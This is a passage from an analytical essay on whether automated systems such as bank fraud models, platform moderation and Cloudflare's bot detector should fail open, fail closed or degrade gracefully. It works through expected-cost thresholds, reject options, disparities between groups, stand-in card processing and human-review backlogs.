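Philosophers disagree about whether this difference matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, think doing harm is no worse than allowing it, while almost all their opponents think it is worse. These opponents may disagree about how much worse. Someone can believe that wrongly freezing $500 is worse than failing to stop a $500 theft without knowing whether it is worse than failing to stop ten such thefts.

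The premise also fits some refusals better than others. A lock that traps a person takes away her freedom to leave, and a bank that freezes her wages takes away the use of her own money. But a platform that declines to publish a stranger's post withholds help it may never have owed him. If it owed him none, it only allows him to go unheard, and the premise gives it no special reason to publish.

The premise is also doubtful when people rely on the institution to protect them. Parents let their children swim because a lifeguard is on duty, so a lifeguard who watches a child drown cannot defend himself by saying that he merely failed to act. Likewise, customers keep their savings in a bank partly because it promises to guard them, and they cannot inspect a payment before it leaves the account. If the bank's computers fail open, they send money to the thief under a rule that the bank chose in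 advance, knowing that some customers would lose money. On this objection, a bank that has taken control of checking payments cannot excuse a missed theft as mere inaction.

A platform may be even more involved if its software recommends a scam to thousands of people and it leaves the post up after learning that it may be fraudulent. It is then failing to stop harm that it helped to start. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025) describes an argument by Hanna (2014) about people who allow themselves to have done harm. The usual ways of showing that this is worse than merely allowing harm seem to imply that it is as bad as doing harm, and the usual ways of showing that it is less bad than doing harm seem to imply that it is no worse than merely allowing it. If Hanna is right, the platform will struggle to argue that its conduct falls between the two.

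The best reply accepts that the institution has a duty to protect people but limits what it may do to others to fulfil it. A lifeguard must enter the water to save a drowning child, but he may not throw a bystander in to reach the child sooner. A bank that must protect its customers from theft should spend its own money first, on reviewers, backup systems and refunds, before it denies innocent customers access to theirs. The bank is responsible for the thefts it misses, but this does not entitle it to prevent them by blocking whomever it likes.

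This reply is convincing when the institution can repair the damage. A bank can refund a stolen €200, but a platform that lets through a post with a woman's address cannot undo the harm once her violent former partner has seen it. Hiding such a post for an hour may be justified even if its author turns out to be innocent.

The reliance argument also applies to people who are wrongly blocked. A tenant whose rent payment is blocked trusted the bank with her wages, just as a theft victim trusted it with his savings. The bank has a duty to both, so it cannot choose between them just by saying that it causes one harm and the thief causes the other. If it can refund a theft but cannot reverse an eviction, it has good reason to let a doubtful rent payment through.

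## The case for choosing the direction by expected harm

The third position is that an institution should take whichever action has the lower expected harm, rather than fail open or closed on principle. A bank, for example, has a duty both to the customer it might wrongly block and to the customer it might fail to protect, so it needs a way to weigh one loss against the other. On this view, it might let through a doubtful payment for groceries but stop a doubtful transfer of somebody's life savings.

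### The threshold for blocking

Let *p* be the probability that a case is harmful, *M* the cost of a missed harm and *B* the cost of a wrongful block. Letting the case through does damage only if the case is harmful, so its expected cost is *pM*. Blocking does damage only if the case is legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is better when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently *p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*)

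The threshold for refusing a payment depends only on the ratio between the cost of missing a fraud and the cost of refusing a legitimate payment. If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. If a missed fraud costs 100 and a wrongly refused payment costs 5, the threshold is 5/105, or 4.76 percent, so the bank should refuse a payment that is 10 percent likely to be fraudulent. For 100 such payments, the expected cost is 1,000 if the bank allows them all and 450 if it refuses them all. Elkan (2001) sets out this rule for classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and notes that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

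*B* and *M* each measure how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one, so they must include any benefit the institution gives up. In Elkan's example, a bank loses $20 in goodwill by refusing a legitimate payment and gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent one, because the refusal may prevent further fraud. When it approves a payment, it earns 2 percent of the amount if the payment is legitimate and loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent. For a payment of *x* dollars, *B* is therefore 20 + 0.02*x* and *M* is *x* + 20. The threshold is about 15 percent for a $100 payment and 4 percent for a $1,000 payment. It never falls below about 2 percent, because the bank also earns more from larger legitimate payments.

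If the bank can trust its estimate of *p*, it needs no separate rule for cases where the AI is unsure. A 50 percent chance of fraud is the most uncertain case possible, but at these costs the bank should clearly refuse the payment.

### Sending the case to a person

C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer (the "reject option"), starting with machines that read printed characters. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) describes a system whose decisions minimise the expected loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the best rule for trading errors against rejections. Under that rule, the machine declines to name a character if its best guess is too likely to be wrong. The cut-off depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection.

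An institution that can make two errors with different costs needs two cut-offs. Let *R* be the cost of a human review, and suppose for now that the reviewer is always right. Review is better than letting the case through if *R* is less than *pM*, and better than blocking it if *R* is less than (1 − *p*)*B*. The institution should therefore refer the case when

*R*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *R*/*B*

If a review costs 2, the bank should refer payments with a fraud probability between 2 and 60 percent, approve those below that range and refuse those above it. Without reviewers, it would refuse everything above 4.76 percent, which includes most of that range, so legitimate customers gain the most from the reviews.

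In this example, a review that costs more than 4.76 is never worthwhile, because the better automatic decision has an average cost of at most 4.76, which it reaches at the threshold.

The range also shrinks if reviewers make mistakes. If they misjudge one in ten fraudulent payments and one in ten legitimate ones, the bank should refer only payments with a fraud probability between about 3 and 17 percent. The upper limit falls so far because each fraud that a reviewer wrongly approves costs 100, while a refusal costs at most 5. The calculation assumes a reviewer is free when the case arrives.

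### A single comparison for an outage

In an outage, *p* equals the base rate, so a single comparison determines the default for everyone. Suppose 0.1 percent of payments are fraudulent and a wrongful refusal still costs 5. The table below shows the costs per 10,000 payments, and its last row assumes a much higher rate of fraud.

| Cost of a missed fraud | Share of payments that are fraudulent | Threshold | Total cost of failing open | Total cost of failing closed |
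|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 4.76% | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 9,990 × 5 = 49,950 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.005% | 10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000 | 9,990 × 5 = 49,950 |
| 100 | 4.76% | 4.76% | 476 × 100 = 47,600 | 9,524 × 5 = 47,620 |

When a missed fraud costs 100, failing closed costs about 50 times as much as failing open. Fraud would have to rise about 48-fold during the outage, from 0.1 to 4.76 percent of payments, for failing closed to become the better choice. Fraud is likely to rise if people learn that the check is down, as customers of the Commercial Bank of Ethiopia did, but a bank that expects a fivefold increase should still fail open.

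Rough estimates are good enough when the margin is this wide. The bank does not need to know whether a missed fraud costs 100 or 300, because failing closed is better only if the cost is above 4,995. If failing open and failing closed had similar costs, a small error in any estimate could reverse the answer.

When a missed fraud costs 100,000, failing closed costs about a twentieth as much as failing open, but only if a wrongful refusal still costs 5. That figure may be realistic for a request to download a customer database, since a legitimate user can usually wait an hour, but it is less realistic for a large payment, which may be the deposit on a house. In Elkan's example, the threshold never falls below 2 percent, so a bank with a base rate of 0.1 percent would fail open for payments of every size. This result includes only the bank's own gains and losses, and it assumes that large payments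 are no more likely to be fraudulent than small ones.

The base rate matters even while the classifier is working, because a score that was right last month can be wrong during a wave of fraud. Elkan shows how to correct the score if fraudulent and legitimate payments each look the same as before and only their proportions have changed. Suppose a payment has a 2 percent chance of being fraudulent when the base rate is 0.1 percent. If the base rate rises to 1 percent, the odds of fraud rise about tenfold, from 1:49 to about 10:49, which is a probability of 17 percent. The bank should now refuse the same payment it would have approved before.

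### Choosing which mistakes a platform makes

Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar, argues that large platforms already make this kind of choice and should do so openly. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) reports that Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content in the last quarter of 2020, or about 1.1 million a day, not counting spam and fake accounts. If only 1 percent of those actions were mistaken, Facebook would have made about 11,000 mistakes a day, in addition to missing some harmful posts. No platform can avoid errors at this scale, so Douek thinks platforms must decide what error rates are acceptable and which kind of error to prefer.

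Her main example is Facebook's March 2020 ban on advertisements for medical face masks, which was meant to stop people from profiting from the pandemic. Facebook's automated systems hampered volunteers who were sewing masks for medical workers, while some scammers' advertisements kept running. With the same technology, Facebook could have stopped more scammers only by also stopping more volunteers. Critics could always find examples of each mistake, but these did not show whether the filter should have been stricter or looser.

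Douek contrasts this approach with American free speech law, which tries above all to avoid wrongly suppressing speech. She argues that a platform cannot follow that example, because it would have to ignore the people harmful posts injure. She also rejects a general preference for removal. When platforms sent their reviewers home early in the pandemic, they could have relied less on AI and left more harmful posts up. Douek dismisses that option because she thinks spam and dangerous misinformation would quickly have made the platforms unusable. The platforms did not try it, so her prediction is weaker evidence than a measured comparison.

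Different services can reasonably make different choices. Cloudflare, for instance, offers its customers a tool that compares uploaded images with known images of child sexual abuse. If the tool requires too close a match, it misses altered copies, but if it accepts too loose a match, false alarms waste the time of the people who handle them. False alarms also harm abused children, because they leave investigators less time for real cases. Cloudflare let each website set its own threshold.

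Douek acknowledges that a platform could use the inevitability of error as an excuse for poor work. In 2020, Facebook left up a militia's event page that called on people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Mark Zuckerberg called this an "operational mistake". It later emerged that users had reported the event 455 times, which was 66 percent of all event reports that day. A platform that ignores such a signal has a faulty system, but outsiders can distinguish this from bad luck only if they have information about the system as a whole. Douek's later paper, *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), urges lawmakers to focus less on correcting individual errors and more on the decisions that platforms make before any particular case arises, which include the default for an outage.

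### Whose losses the institution counts

The institution that chooses *B* and *M* often bears only part of either cost. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) gives the example of a loan. The lender wants to approve only applicants who will probably repay, the applicant wants approval regardless, and society also wants the system to treat groups fairly. Designers usually adopt the lender's view. Probabl's tutorial on card fraud, *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, aims to find the best policy for a given "business metric", which need not include the customer's losses.

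Suppose the bank's cost of 5 for a wrongful refusal covers only the risk of the customer taking her business elsewhere. If her own losses, such as a late fee on her rent, bring the total to 50, the threshold rises from 4.76 to 33 percent. The bank would then approve a payment with a 20 percent chance of being fraudulent, which it refuses at the lower threshold. The bank can also set *M* too low. If it counts a missed fraud as 10 instead of 100 because it can pass most fraud losses on to shops, the threshold again rises to 33 percent, but this time the bank lets through frauds it should have stopped.

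Some losses are also hard to compare. Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court likened balancing unlike interests to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Douek accepts that platforms lack both the authority and the expertise to weigh free speech against public health or safety, and that they have a commercial interest in the result. But she thinks they can't avoid it, because anyone who writes a moderation rule has to weigh these interests.

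The threshold formula supports her on this point, because any default implies a ratio between the two costs. In the earlier welfare example, 80 of the 100 people whose payments the office wants to stop are not entitled to them. Continuing to pay everyone until the hearings is better only if 80 percent is below *B*/(*B* + *M*), which means that *B* must be more than four times *M*. An office that keeps paying must therefore believe that withholding $500 from a family entitled to it is more than four times as bad as overpaying someone else by $500. That is plausible if the family would go hungry without the money. An office that stops the payments at once is judging, even if it has never written down a number, that withholding the money is at most four times as bad.

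Adding up expected harm can also hide how it is distributed. If each wrongful refusal counts as 5 units of harm, a thousand of them total 5,000, whether they fall on a thousand customers once each or on 20 customers 50 times each. A single refusal is a nuisance, while a customer refused 50 times effectively has no bank account. The bank could correct for this by raising *B* each time it refuses the same customer, but only if it keeps track of who was refused.

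Minimising average cost is also harder to justify when there are few cases. Varshney points out that the usual justification relies on large numbers, and that a system making only a handful of decisions may do much worse than its average. He suggests that a medical classifier for a few patients should limit the worst error instead. A card network can expect its losses to average out over millions of payments, but that doesn't help a tenant who loses her home because one payment was blocked.

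### Scores for unfamiliar cases

The threshold works only if *p* is roughly right, and *p* is least reliable for the kinds of cases the classifier has seldom seen. A classifier in effect draws a boundary between harmful and harmless cases and usually reports low confidence near it. Varshney explains that this makes sense where the training data contain many examples, because the two kinds of case overlap there. Where there are no examples, the boundary's position depends on the model's design, and distance from it means little. A new kind of scam can lie far on the harmless side and receive a fraud score of nearly zero. The bank then approves it automatically, so its rule for doubtful cases never applies.

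In *Abstaining Machine Learning*, Schuster (2024) distinguishes between abstaining because a case is ambiguous and abstaining because it is an outlier, unlike the cases in the training data. Referring payments with scores between 2 and 60 percent deals only with ambiguity. To catch outliers, the bank needs a separate test of how closely a payment resembles those the model learned from. Varshney recommends always sending rare combinations of features to a person. But in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) add that this only works if there is time for review. If a system has to act within milliseconds, they see no alternative to something like the dead man's switch on a train, which stops the train if the driver lets go.

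Stopping is not always the safer choice for a payment, however, and the right default for an unfamiliar case depends on what the institution assumes before it has any evidence. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, compare a group of three people, none of whom has the characteristic that the model is looking for, with a group of 100 people, none of whom has it either. The observed rate is zero in both groups, but the evidence is much weaker in the first. If every possible rate is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate after finding *K* instances among *N* people is

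(*K* + 1) / (*N* + 2)

This gives 20 percent for the group of three and about 1 percent for the group of 100. If these were payments and the threshold were 4.76 percent, the bank would refuse the unfamiliar kind and approve the familiar one. But the bank already knows that only 0.1 percent of all payments are fraudulent. If it starts from that rate, three harmless examples leave the estimate at or below 0.1 percent, and it should approve both kinds. Starting from the base rate therefore favours failing open, unless there is reason to think unfamiliar payments are more often fraudulent. There may well be, since thieves invent new methods to get past the model.

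O'Neill and Costello also describe a case in which more evidence does not help. If 100 people have identical records and exactly 50 of them have the characteristic, a system that treats identical people alike must be wrong about half of them. Their classifier declines to answer, because the evidence rules out both possible answers. Under the expected-cost rule, a bank would refuse all 100, since missing 50 frauds would cost 5,000 and wrongly refusing 50 payments would cost 250. Abstaining makes sense if the aim is to describe each person accurately, but the bank still has to decide what to do with the payments.

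A model can also be right on average and wrong about a particular group. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model is well calibrated if, for example, 6 percent of the cases it scores at 6 percent turn out to be harmful. This can be true of the whole population but not of the groups within it, and developers rarely check. Suppose 10,000 payments have a score of 6 percent and 600 of them are fraudulent. If 2,000 of these payments come from recent immigrants and only 20 of those are fraudulent, the true rate for that group is 1 percent. The bank refuses all 10,000 because 6 percent is above the threshold. It therefore wrongly refuses 1,980 of the immigrants' payments, at a cost of 9,900, to prevent fraud worth 2,000.

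Better thresholds can reduce the damage from poor probability estimates. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) show that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are wrong, and they propose a separate threshold for each class. This method performed better in their tests on remote-sensing images.

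Changing the threshold does not help much if the model ranks cases wrongly. If harmful payments often receive lower scores than legitimate ones, every threshold will let through some harmful payments and stop some legitimate ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) divides the shortfall of abstaining classifiers into five sources, including ranking errors and "deployment slack". An institution has to know which source is largest before it can choose a remedy.

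### How abstaining can widen gaps between groups

Declining to decide doubtful cases should make the remaining decisions more accurate, but the improvement may not reach everyone. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which a misleading clue works for most cases but fails for some. For example, many patients with fluid around the lung have a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, including some who have not been diagnosed or treated.

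Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more often. For the group with the lowest accuracy at the start, the results were much worse:

- On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to identify hair colour, accuracy for this group fell as the model abstained more.
- On X-rays, photographs of birds and online comments that the model had to classify as toxic or not, it rose at some levels of abstention and fell at others.
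- On pairs of sentences, where the model had to judge whether one followed from the other, it rose from 65 to 75 percent when the model abstained on half the cases. But accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77 to 95 percent, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

Abstaining when unsure can lower accuracy for the worst-off group because the models were often confident when they were wrong about that group. For example, a model assessing 100 patients without a chest tube might be confident about 50 and right about 20 of them, but unsure about the other 50 and right about 25. Its accuracy would be 45 percent if it decided every case and 40 percent if it decided only those it was confident about, because abstaining would remove the cases it got right more often.

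Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a hypothetical one that made the same number of correct and incorrect predictions as the real model but spread them without regard to group. The real models did substantially worse for the worst-off group. Earlier research had found misleading clues in the datasets used in the study, so the results do not show how common the problem is elsewhere.

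A minority can also suffer because the model abstains on it too often. O'Neill and Costello argue that a model with a confidence threshold abstains most on small groups, because it has the least evidence about them. They sorted people in Adult, a standard dataset for testing classifiers, into groups with identical recorded characteristics. Of the non-white people, 37 percent were in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9 percent of white people. Their own classifier also uses evidence about the larger groups that a small group's members belong to, so it doesn't abstain merely because a group is small.

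The default determines what happens to people the model is unsure about. Suppose a bank's model is unsure about 20 percent of the 1,000 applicants from a minority and 5 percent of the 9,000 others. If the bank refuses every doubtful applicant, it refuses 200 people from the minority and 450 others. The minority makes up 10 percent of the applicants but 31 percent of these refusals.

Failing open can also harm the minority. If a platform's classifier is often unsure about posts in a particular language, failing closed silences the people who speak it. But failing open leaves threats in that language visible, mostly to those same people.

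Referring doubtful cases to a person also creates unequal treatment. Sargeant and colleagues examined consumer credit and predictions of reoffending under UK law. If a system withholds its uncertain predictions and leaves those cases to unaided staff, some applicants get a quick, consistent decision while others wait longer and depend on which loan officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this may be unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 if one group receives more of the uncertain predictions, even though the threshold is the same for everyone. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* also warns of "strategic abstention", in which an institution uses uncertainty as a pretext to defer people it would prefer not to serve.

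Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show staff every prediction and mark the uncertain ones with a yellow flag. They think this is easier to defend in law, but they do not know whether it leads to better decisions, because people often follow a model's recommendation even when it is wrong. Staff must also read the flag, so this approach does not help a customer whose payment the bank must approve or refuse within seconds.

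Jones and colleagues had more success by changing the model. They trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before allowing them to abstain, and abstaining then improved accuracy for all the groups. To use this method, developers must know which group each training example belongs to. A bank that has never recorded its customers' ethnicity, perhaps in order to treat them equally, cannot use it to equalise accuracy between ethnic groups.

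## The case for a reduced service in place of either

The fourth position holds that a well-designed system rarely forces an institution to choose between letting everyone through and blocking everyone. A bank whose fraud model is down can approve purchases up to €50. A platform can show a doubtful post to its author's followers without recommending it to strangers, and a website can keep admitting people it verified last week. Engineers call this graceful degradation. It preserves most of the service for legitimate users while limiting what a thief can gain.

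### How one oversized file shut out real visitors

On 18 November 2025, a fault in an AI system at Cloudflare made many websites unreachable for about three hours. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a person or a program sent each request to its customers' websites. Customers can write rules that use this estimate, the bot score, to block likely bots. The model bases the score on a list of traits, called features. Cloudflare rebuilds this list every few minutes and sends it to its whole network, because attackers change their tactics quickly.

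Cloudflare (2025) traces the fault to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. After the change, the query that built the model's feature list also picked up duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features and the software had room for 200, but the new list had more than 200.

The effect on a website depended on which version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles incoming requests, it was using. The newer version crashed when it read the list, so visitors saw an error page. The older version kept running but could not calculate scores properly and gave every request a zero. Customers' bot-blocking rules treated requests scored zero as bots and turned away large numbers of real people. Customers whose rules did not use the score noticed nothing.

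Nobody at Cloudflare had chosen how either proxy would fail. The newer one failed closed, and its error pages at least made the fault visible. The older one failed silently, and the customers' own rules blocked visitors because of the false score. If the same fault had produced a high score, those rules would have let every bot in.

The fault was also hard to diagnose because only part of the database had the new permissions at first. Each new file could be good or bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, which runs on separate systems, went down by coincidence. At 13:05 they moved two affected services to the older proxy, where the fault did less damage. By 14:30 they had replaced the file with an earlier version, and all services were normal by 17:06. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis*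 (2025), which used measurements from outside the company, also found that the errors occurred when the bot detector tried to evaluate requests.

The failure spread to services that had little to do with detecting bots. Most people who tried to log in through Access, which controls entry to companies' internal applications, got an error page, while those already logged in could carry on. Cloudflare's customers also had trouble reaching their own settings because the login page relied on Turnstile, a Cloudflare tool for telling people from bots, which had also failed. A website owner might therefore have been unable to log in to switch off the rule blocking her visitors.

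Cloudflare's email filter did better. It lost one source of information about senders' reputations and caught spam less accurately, but it kept processing mail. Cloudflare reports no critical effect on customers, though this is its own assessment.

### Running on the last version that worked

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, which affected about 28 percent of its web traffic for 25 minutes. Engineers had turned off an internal testing tool with a "killswitch", which quickly disables faulty rules. They had never used it on that type of rule, and it exposed a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. The outage did not involve AI, but it shows that a safety mechanism can cause a failure if nobody has tested it under the conditions in which it will run.

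After the November fault, Cloudflare (2025) promised that software receiving a corrupt file would return to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it. It also said some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed. Cloudflare's recovery plan, *Code Orange* (2025), identifies two places where better defaults could have contained the fault. The program that read the file could have used tested defaults, and the proxy could have let traffic through when the bot detector crashed.

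On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced that it had finished the work and set out an order of preference. A system should first "fail stale", meaning it keeps running on the last version known to work. If it cannot, it should fail open or closed, depending on whether a service with reduced functions is better than none. Under the new procedure, the bot detector rejects an unreadable file and keeps the old one, or fails open if there is no old one. Cloudflare considers this much better than downtime.

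That is sensible for most websites, since a few hours of extra bots do less damage than turning every visitor away. It is less clearly sensible for a shop about to sell 5,000 concert tickets, because bots could buy most of them before the detector recovers. Such a shop might prefer to close for an hour, so it matters that websites using the detector can choose.

Passing traffic without a score also leaves part of the decision to the customer's rules. A rule that blocks requests scoring below 30 may let a request with no score through, while a rule that admits only requests scoring 30 or more may refuse it. A customer could have written either rule without thinking about missing scores, so Cloudflare would have to define what each one does when there is no score.

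Failing stale works well if little has changed since the last good version. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, and five join and five leave each day. If its door system runs on yesterday's list, it wrongly refuses five new employees and wrongly admits five former ones. Failing closed would lock out all 10,000, and failing open would admit anyone. After a month on the old list, however, the system would make about 150 errors of each kind, and one of the former employees may have left because he was caught stealing. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against reusing old permission checks because of this danger. A company can limit it by setting an expiry date for the old list and having staff remove urgent cases by hand.

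The method also requires the system to recognise that the new version is bad. Cloudflare's file was too long, which software can easily detect, but a file of the right length with wrong contents might pass the same test and replace the good one. Cloudflare therefore releases most changes gradually and reverses them if its monitoring detects a problem. In one system that runs customers' programs, it starts with free users. This limits the damage, but those users bear more of the risk from a faulty update. Gradual release also delays updates meant to stop a new attack, although Cloudflare thinks it rarely needs to change its whole network within seconds.

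Switching to an older version of the model does not help when the current one is working but unsure about a single payment or post. The institution then has to reduce the service it offers the person involved.

### What happens to a card payment when the bank does not answer

Card networks have long had a reduced service called stand-in processing, in which someone else answers a payment request on behalf of a bank that is offline. According to Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*, Visa provides it to every bank that issues cards on its network, and each bank sets its own rules. It works roughly as follows:

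1. A customer taps her card, and the shop's request goes through the card network to her bank.
2. The bank does not reply within the time limit.
3. The network, or a company that processes payments for the bank, applies limits that the bank set beforehand.
4. It approves or declines the payment and sends the answer to the shop.
5. It stores a message about the decision and sends it to the bank once the bank is back online, so that the bank can update the account.

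The time limit can be as short as two seconds. Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* describes a service for businesses that issue their own cards. If the business does not answer in that time, Stripe approves or declines the payment according to a setting the business chose in advance. A fallback called Autopilot, which applies a fixed set of rules, also covers replies that Stripe cannot process. According to Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations*, Stripe records whether it used Autopilot because of an error or a timeout. This helps prevent the problem described earlier, in which a bank later mistakes a payment declined during an outage for one it judged suspicious.

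Stand-in processing can also fail closed. Paymentology's *Stand-in Processing* describes a basic version that declines every payment if the bank does not reply, and an enhanced version that approves payments meeting the bank's criteria. These can include card type, a spending limit and a measure of risk, and the bank can also supply account balances. Suppose the last known balance was €300 and the limit is €100 per payment. The enhanced version would approve €40 for groceries and decline €900 for a laptop, while the basic version would decline both. If the customer had emptied her account since the bank last sent balances, the enhanced version might still approve the groceries, but the bank's loss would be small.

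The failures in Ethiopia and Ireland, which let customers take money they didn't have, show why such limits are useful. If a bank allows each card three payments of up to €50 during an outage, nobody can take more than €150 with one card, however quickly the news spreads.

### When a reduced service is worth offering

The expected-harm calculation can show when a reduced service beats both failing open and failing closed. As before, *p* is the probability that a case is harmful, *M* the cost of a missed harm and *B* the cost of a wrongful block. Let *f* be the fraction of *M* that still occurs under the reduced service, and *g* the fraction of *B* that remains. The expected cost is then

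*pfM* + (1 − *p*)*gB*

This is lower than the cost of letting the case through and the cost of blocking it when

*gB* / ((1 − *f*)*M*) < *p* / (1 − *p*) < (1 − *g*)*B* / (*fM*)

No value of *p* satisfies this unless *f* + *g* is less than 1. A reduced service therefore has to remove more of one error than it keeps of the other.

A spending cap during an outage can meet this condition easily, because most honest purchases are small. In the earlier outage example, where a missed fraud cost 100, failing open cost 1,000 per 10,000 payments and failing closed cost 49,950. If a cap lets through 20 percent of the usual fraud losses and causes 1 percent of the harm of refusing everyone, it costs about 700. If it causes 5 percent of that harm, it costs about 2,700, and the bank would do better to approve everything. Even then, the cap is the better choice if fraud rises tenfold because people learn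 of the outage, since it would cost about 4,500 and failing open would cost 10,000.

Some services are of little use when only part of them is available. If a bank sends half of a doubtful rent payment, a thief may still get half the money, while an honest tenant may still face eviction. Suppose sending half does 0.5 of the harm of paying a thief in full (*f*) and 0.9 of the harm of blocking an honest tenant's whole payment (*g*). These add up to 1.4, and whenever the sum is more than 1, sending half is never the best choice. Half a food allowance is more useful, because a family can still buy the most urgent half of its groceries.

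### Predicting what an absent bank would decide

Fixed limits can still refuse many legitimate payments. Visa's *Smarter STIP* reports that banks approve 93 percent of payments on average when they are available, compared with 67 percent under stand-in processing in outages it calls "influential". The limits were the same for every card in a given number range, regardless of the customer's history, and Visa thinks banks set them too conservatively. Banks have reason to be cautious, because they may have to bear the loss on payments approved in their name.

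In February 2019, a large Canadian payment processor went offline for eight hours, and stand-in processing declined all 600,000 payments. If the banks would have approved 93 percent of them, about 558,000 were declined unnecessarily. A month earlier, during a three-hour outage at a large Latin American bank, stand-in processing approved only 49 percent of payments and declined 200,000.

Visa (2020) introduced a model that predicts whether the customer's bank would have approved a payment. Visa trained it on billions of transactions from a six-month period, grouped by account so that the model could learn from each customer's history. Most of these transactions took place while the banks were online, because outages provided too few examples and no reliable record of what the bank would have decided.

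Visa reports that the model's decisions matched the bank's 95 percent of the time on average in an internal test on past transactions from the last quarter of 2019. The test covered cards worldwide, but it did not measure the model during real outages, when the mix of payments may differ.

The 95 percent agreement rate also looks less impressive beside the approval rate. If banks approve 93 percent of payments, a rule that approved everything would agree with them 93 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the two figures may come from different samples, but the model's main advantage over approving everything is probably that it makes different mistakes.

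In Visa's robustness test for the United States, the model's approval rate stayed within about 1 percent of the banks' own over six months, so it must have wrongly approved about as many payments as it wrongly declined. Suppose the model and the banks each approve 93 percent of 10,000 payments but disagree about 500. The model then approves 250 payments that the banks would have declined and declines 250 that they would have approved. Approving everything would produce 700 unwanted approvals and no unwanted refusals. Compared with that, the model prevents 450 unwanted approvals but adds 250 unwanted refusals, which is an improvement if an unwanted approval does more than about 56 percent as much harm as an unwanted refusal.

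It clearly does for fraud, but Visa notes that suspected fraud causes only a small portion of declines. Most are due to activity limits or a lack of funds. If a customer with €10 in her account buys €15 of medicine, the bank may lose little by approving the payment, while a refusal could harm her. The model also copies the bank's mistakes. If a bank refuses too many payments from customers who have recently moved to the country, a model that reproduces its decisions perfectly will do the same.

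Other evidence shows that the model raised approval rates, as intended. Visa found that the model could reduce declines by up to 50 percent "in some cases", but this figure came from an internal analysis of one American bank. During a later outage at a European bank, approvals were higher than under earlier stand-in processing, by more than 30 percent for purchases made without the physical card and by 20 percent for purchases in person. Neither result shows how many of the additional approvals led to losses.

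### When the fallback is a person

Referring a doubtful case to a human reviewer seems to avoid the choice between failing open and failing closed only while a reviewer is available. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 cases a day and refers 2 percent of them, or 20,000, to 100 reviewers who can each handle 200 a day. If the model can't reliably classify a new kind of post and the referral rate rises to 6 percent, reviewers receive 60,000 cases a day and the backlog grows by 40,000 a day.

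After five days, 200,000 cases are waiting. Even if the referral rate returns to 2 percent, the backlog does not shrink, because new cases take up all the reviewers' time. If reviewers take the oldest cases first, each new case waits ten days. The platform could clear the backlog in ten days with another 100 reviewers, but it would have to find and train them first. It could also ask its existing reviewers to work faster, but going from 200 to 600 cases in an eight-hour day would cut the time for each case from 2.4 minutes to 48 seconds.

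The waiting cases need a default too. If 10 percent of the 200,000 waiting posts are harmful, hiding them all blocks 180,000 harmless posts, while leaving them up exposes people to 20,000 harmful ones.

A better response is to refer fewer cases when the queue is full. In the earlier bank example, an accurate review saves the most near the threshold of 4.76 percent. Before counting the reviewer's time, it saves an average of 4.76 at the threshold, 3 for a payment with a 3 percent chance of fraud, and 2.5 for one with a 50 percent chance. If the bank can do only a third of its usual reviews, it should keep the ones that save the most and decide the rest automatically. More of those automatic decisions will be wrong than if staff had reviewed them, but no customer will wait ten days for an answer.

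Human review is even less adequate in an outage. If the platform's model stops working and all 1,000,000 cases go to reviewers, each day of the outage creates 50 days of work. Reviewers may also be unavailable, as they were for many platforms in 2020.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. It also reports that so many cars requested a confirmation check that a backlog formed, and the delays added to congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) described taxis freezing and causing traffic jams. Waymo paused its service in the area and said it would give the cars more information about power cuts.

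The model must also refer the right cases. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained a language model to answer "yes", "no" or "to be decided", using examples of all three. It was right on 83 percent of 44,597 test cases. It did worst on "to be decided", with an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.83 for "yes" and 0.85 for "no". (F1 combines the share of relevant cases a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct.) Chandrasekaran, who works for the company whose model was tested, argues that a needless referral can do less harm than a wrong decision because it usually only triggers a review. That is true while reviewers have time, but when the queue is full, each needless referral delays somebody else's case.

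### When only part of the system fails

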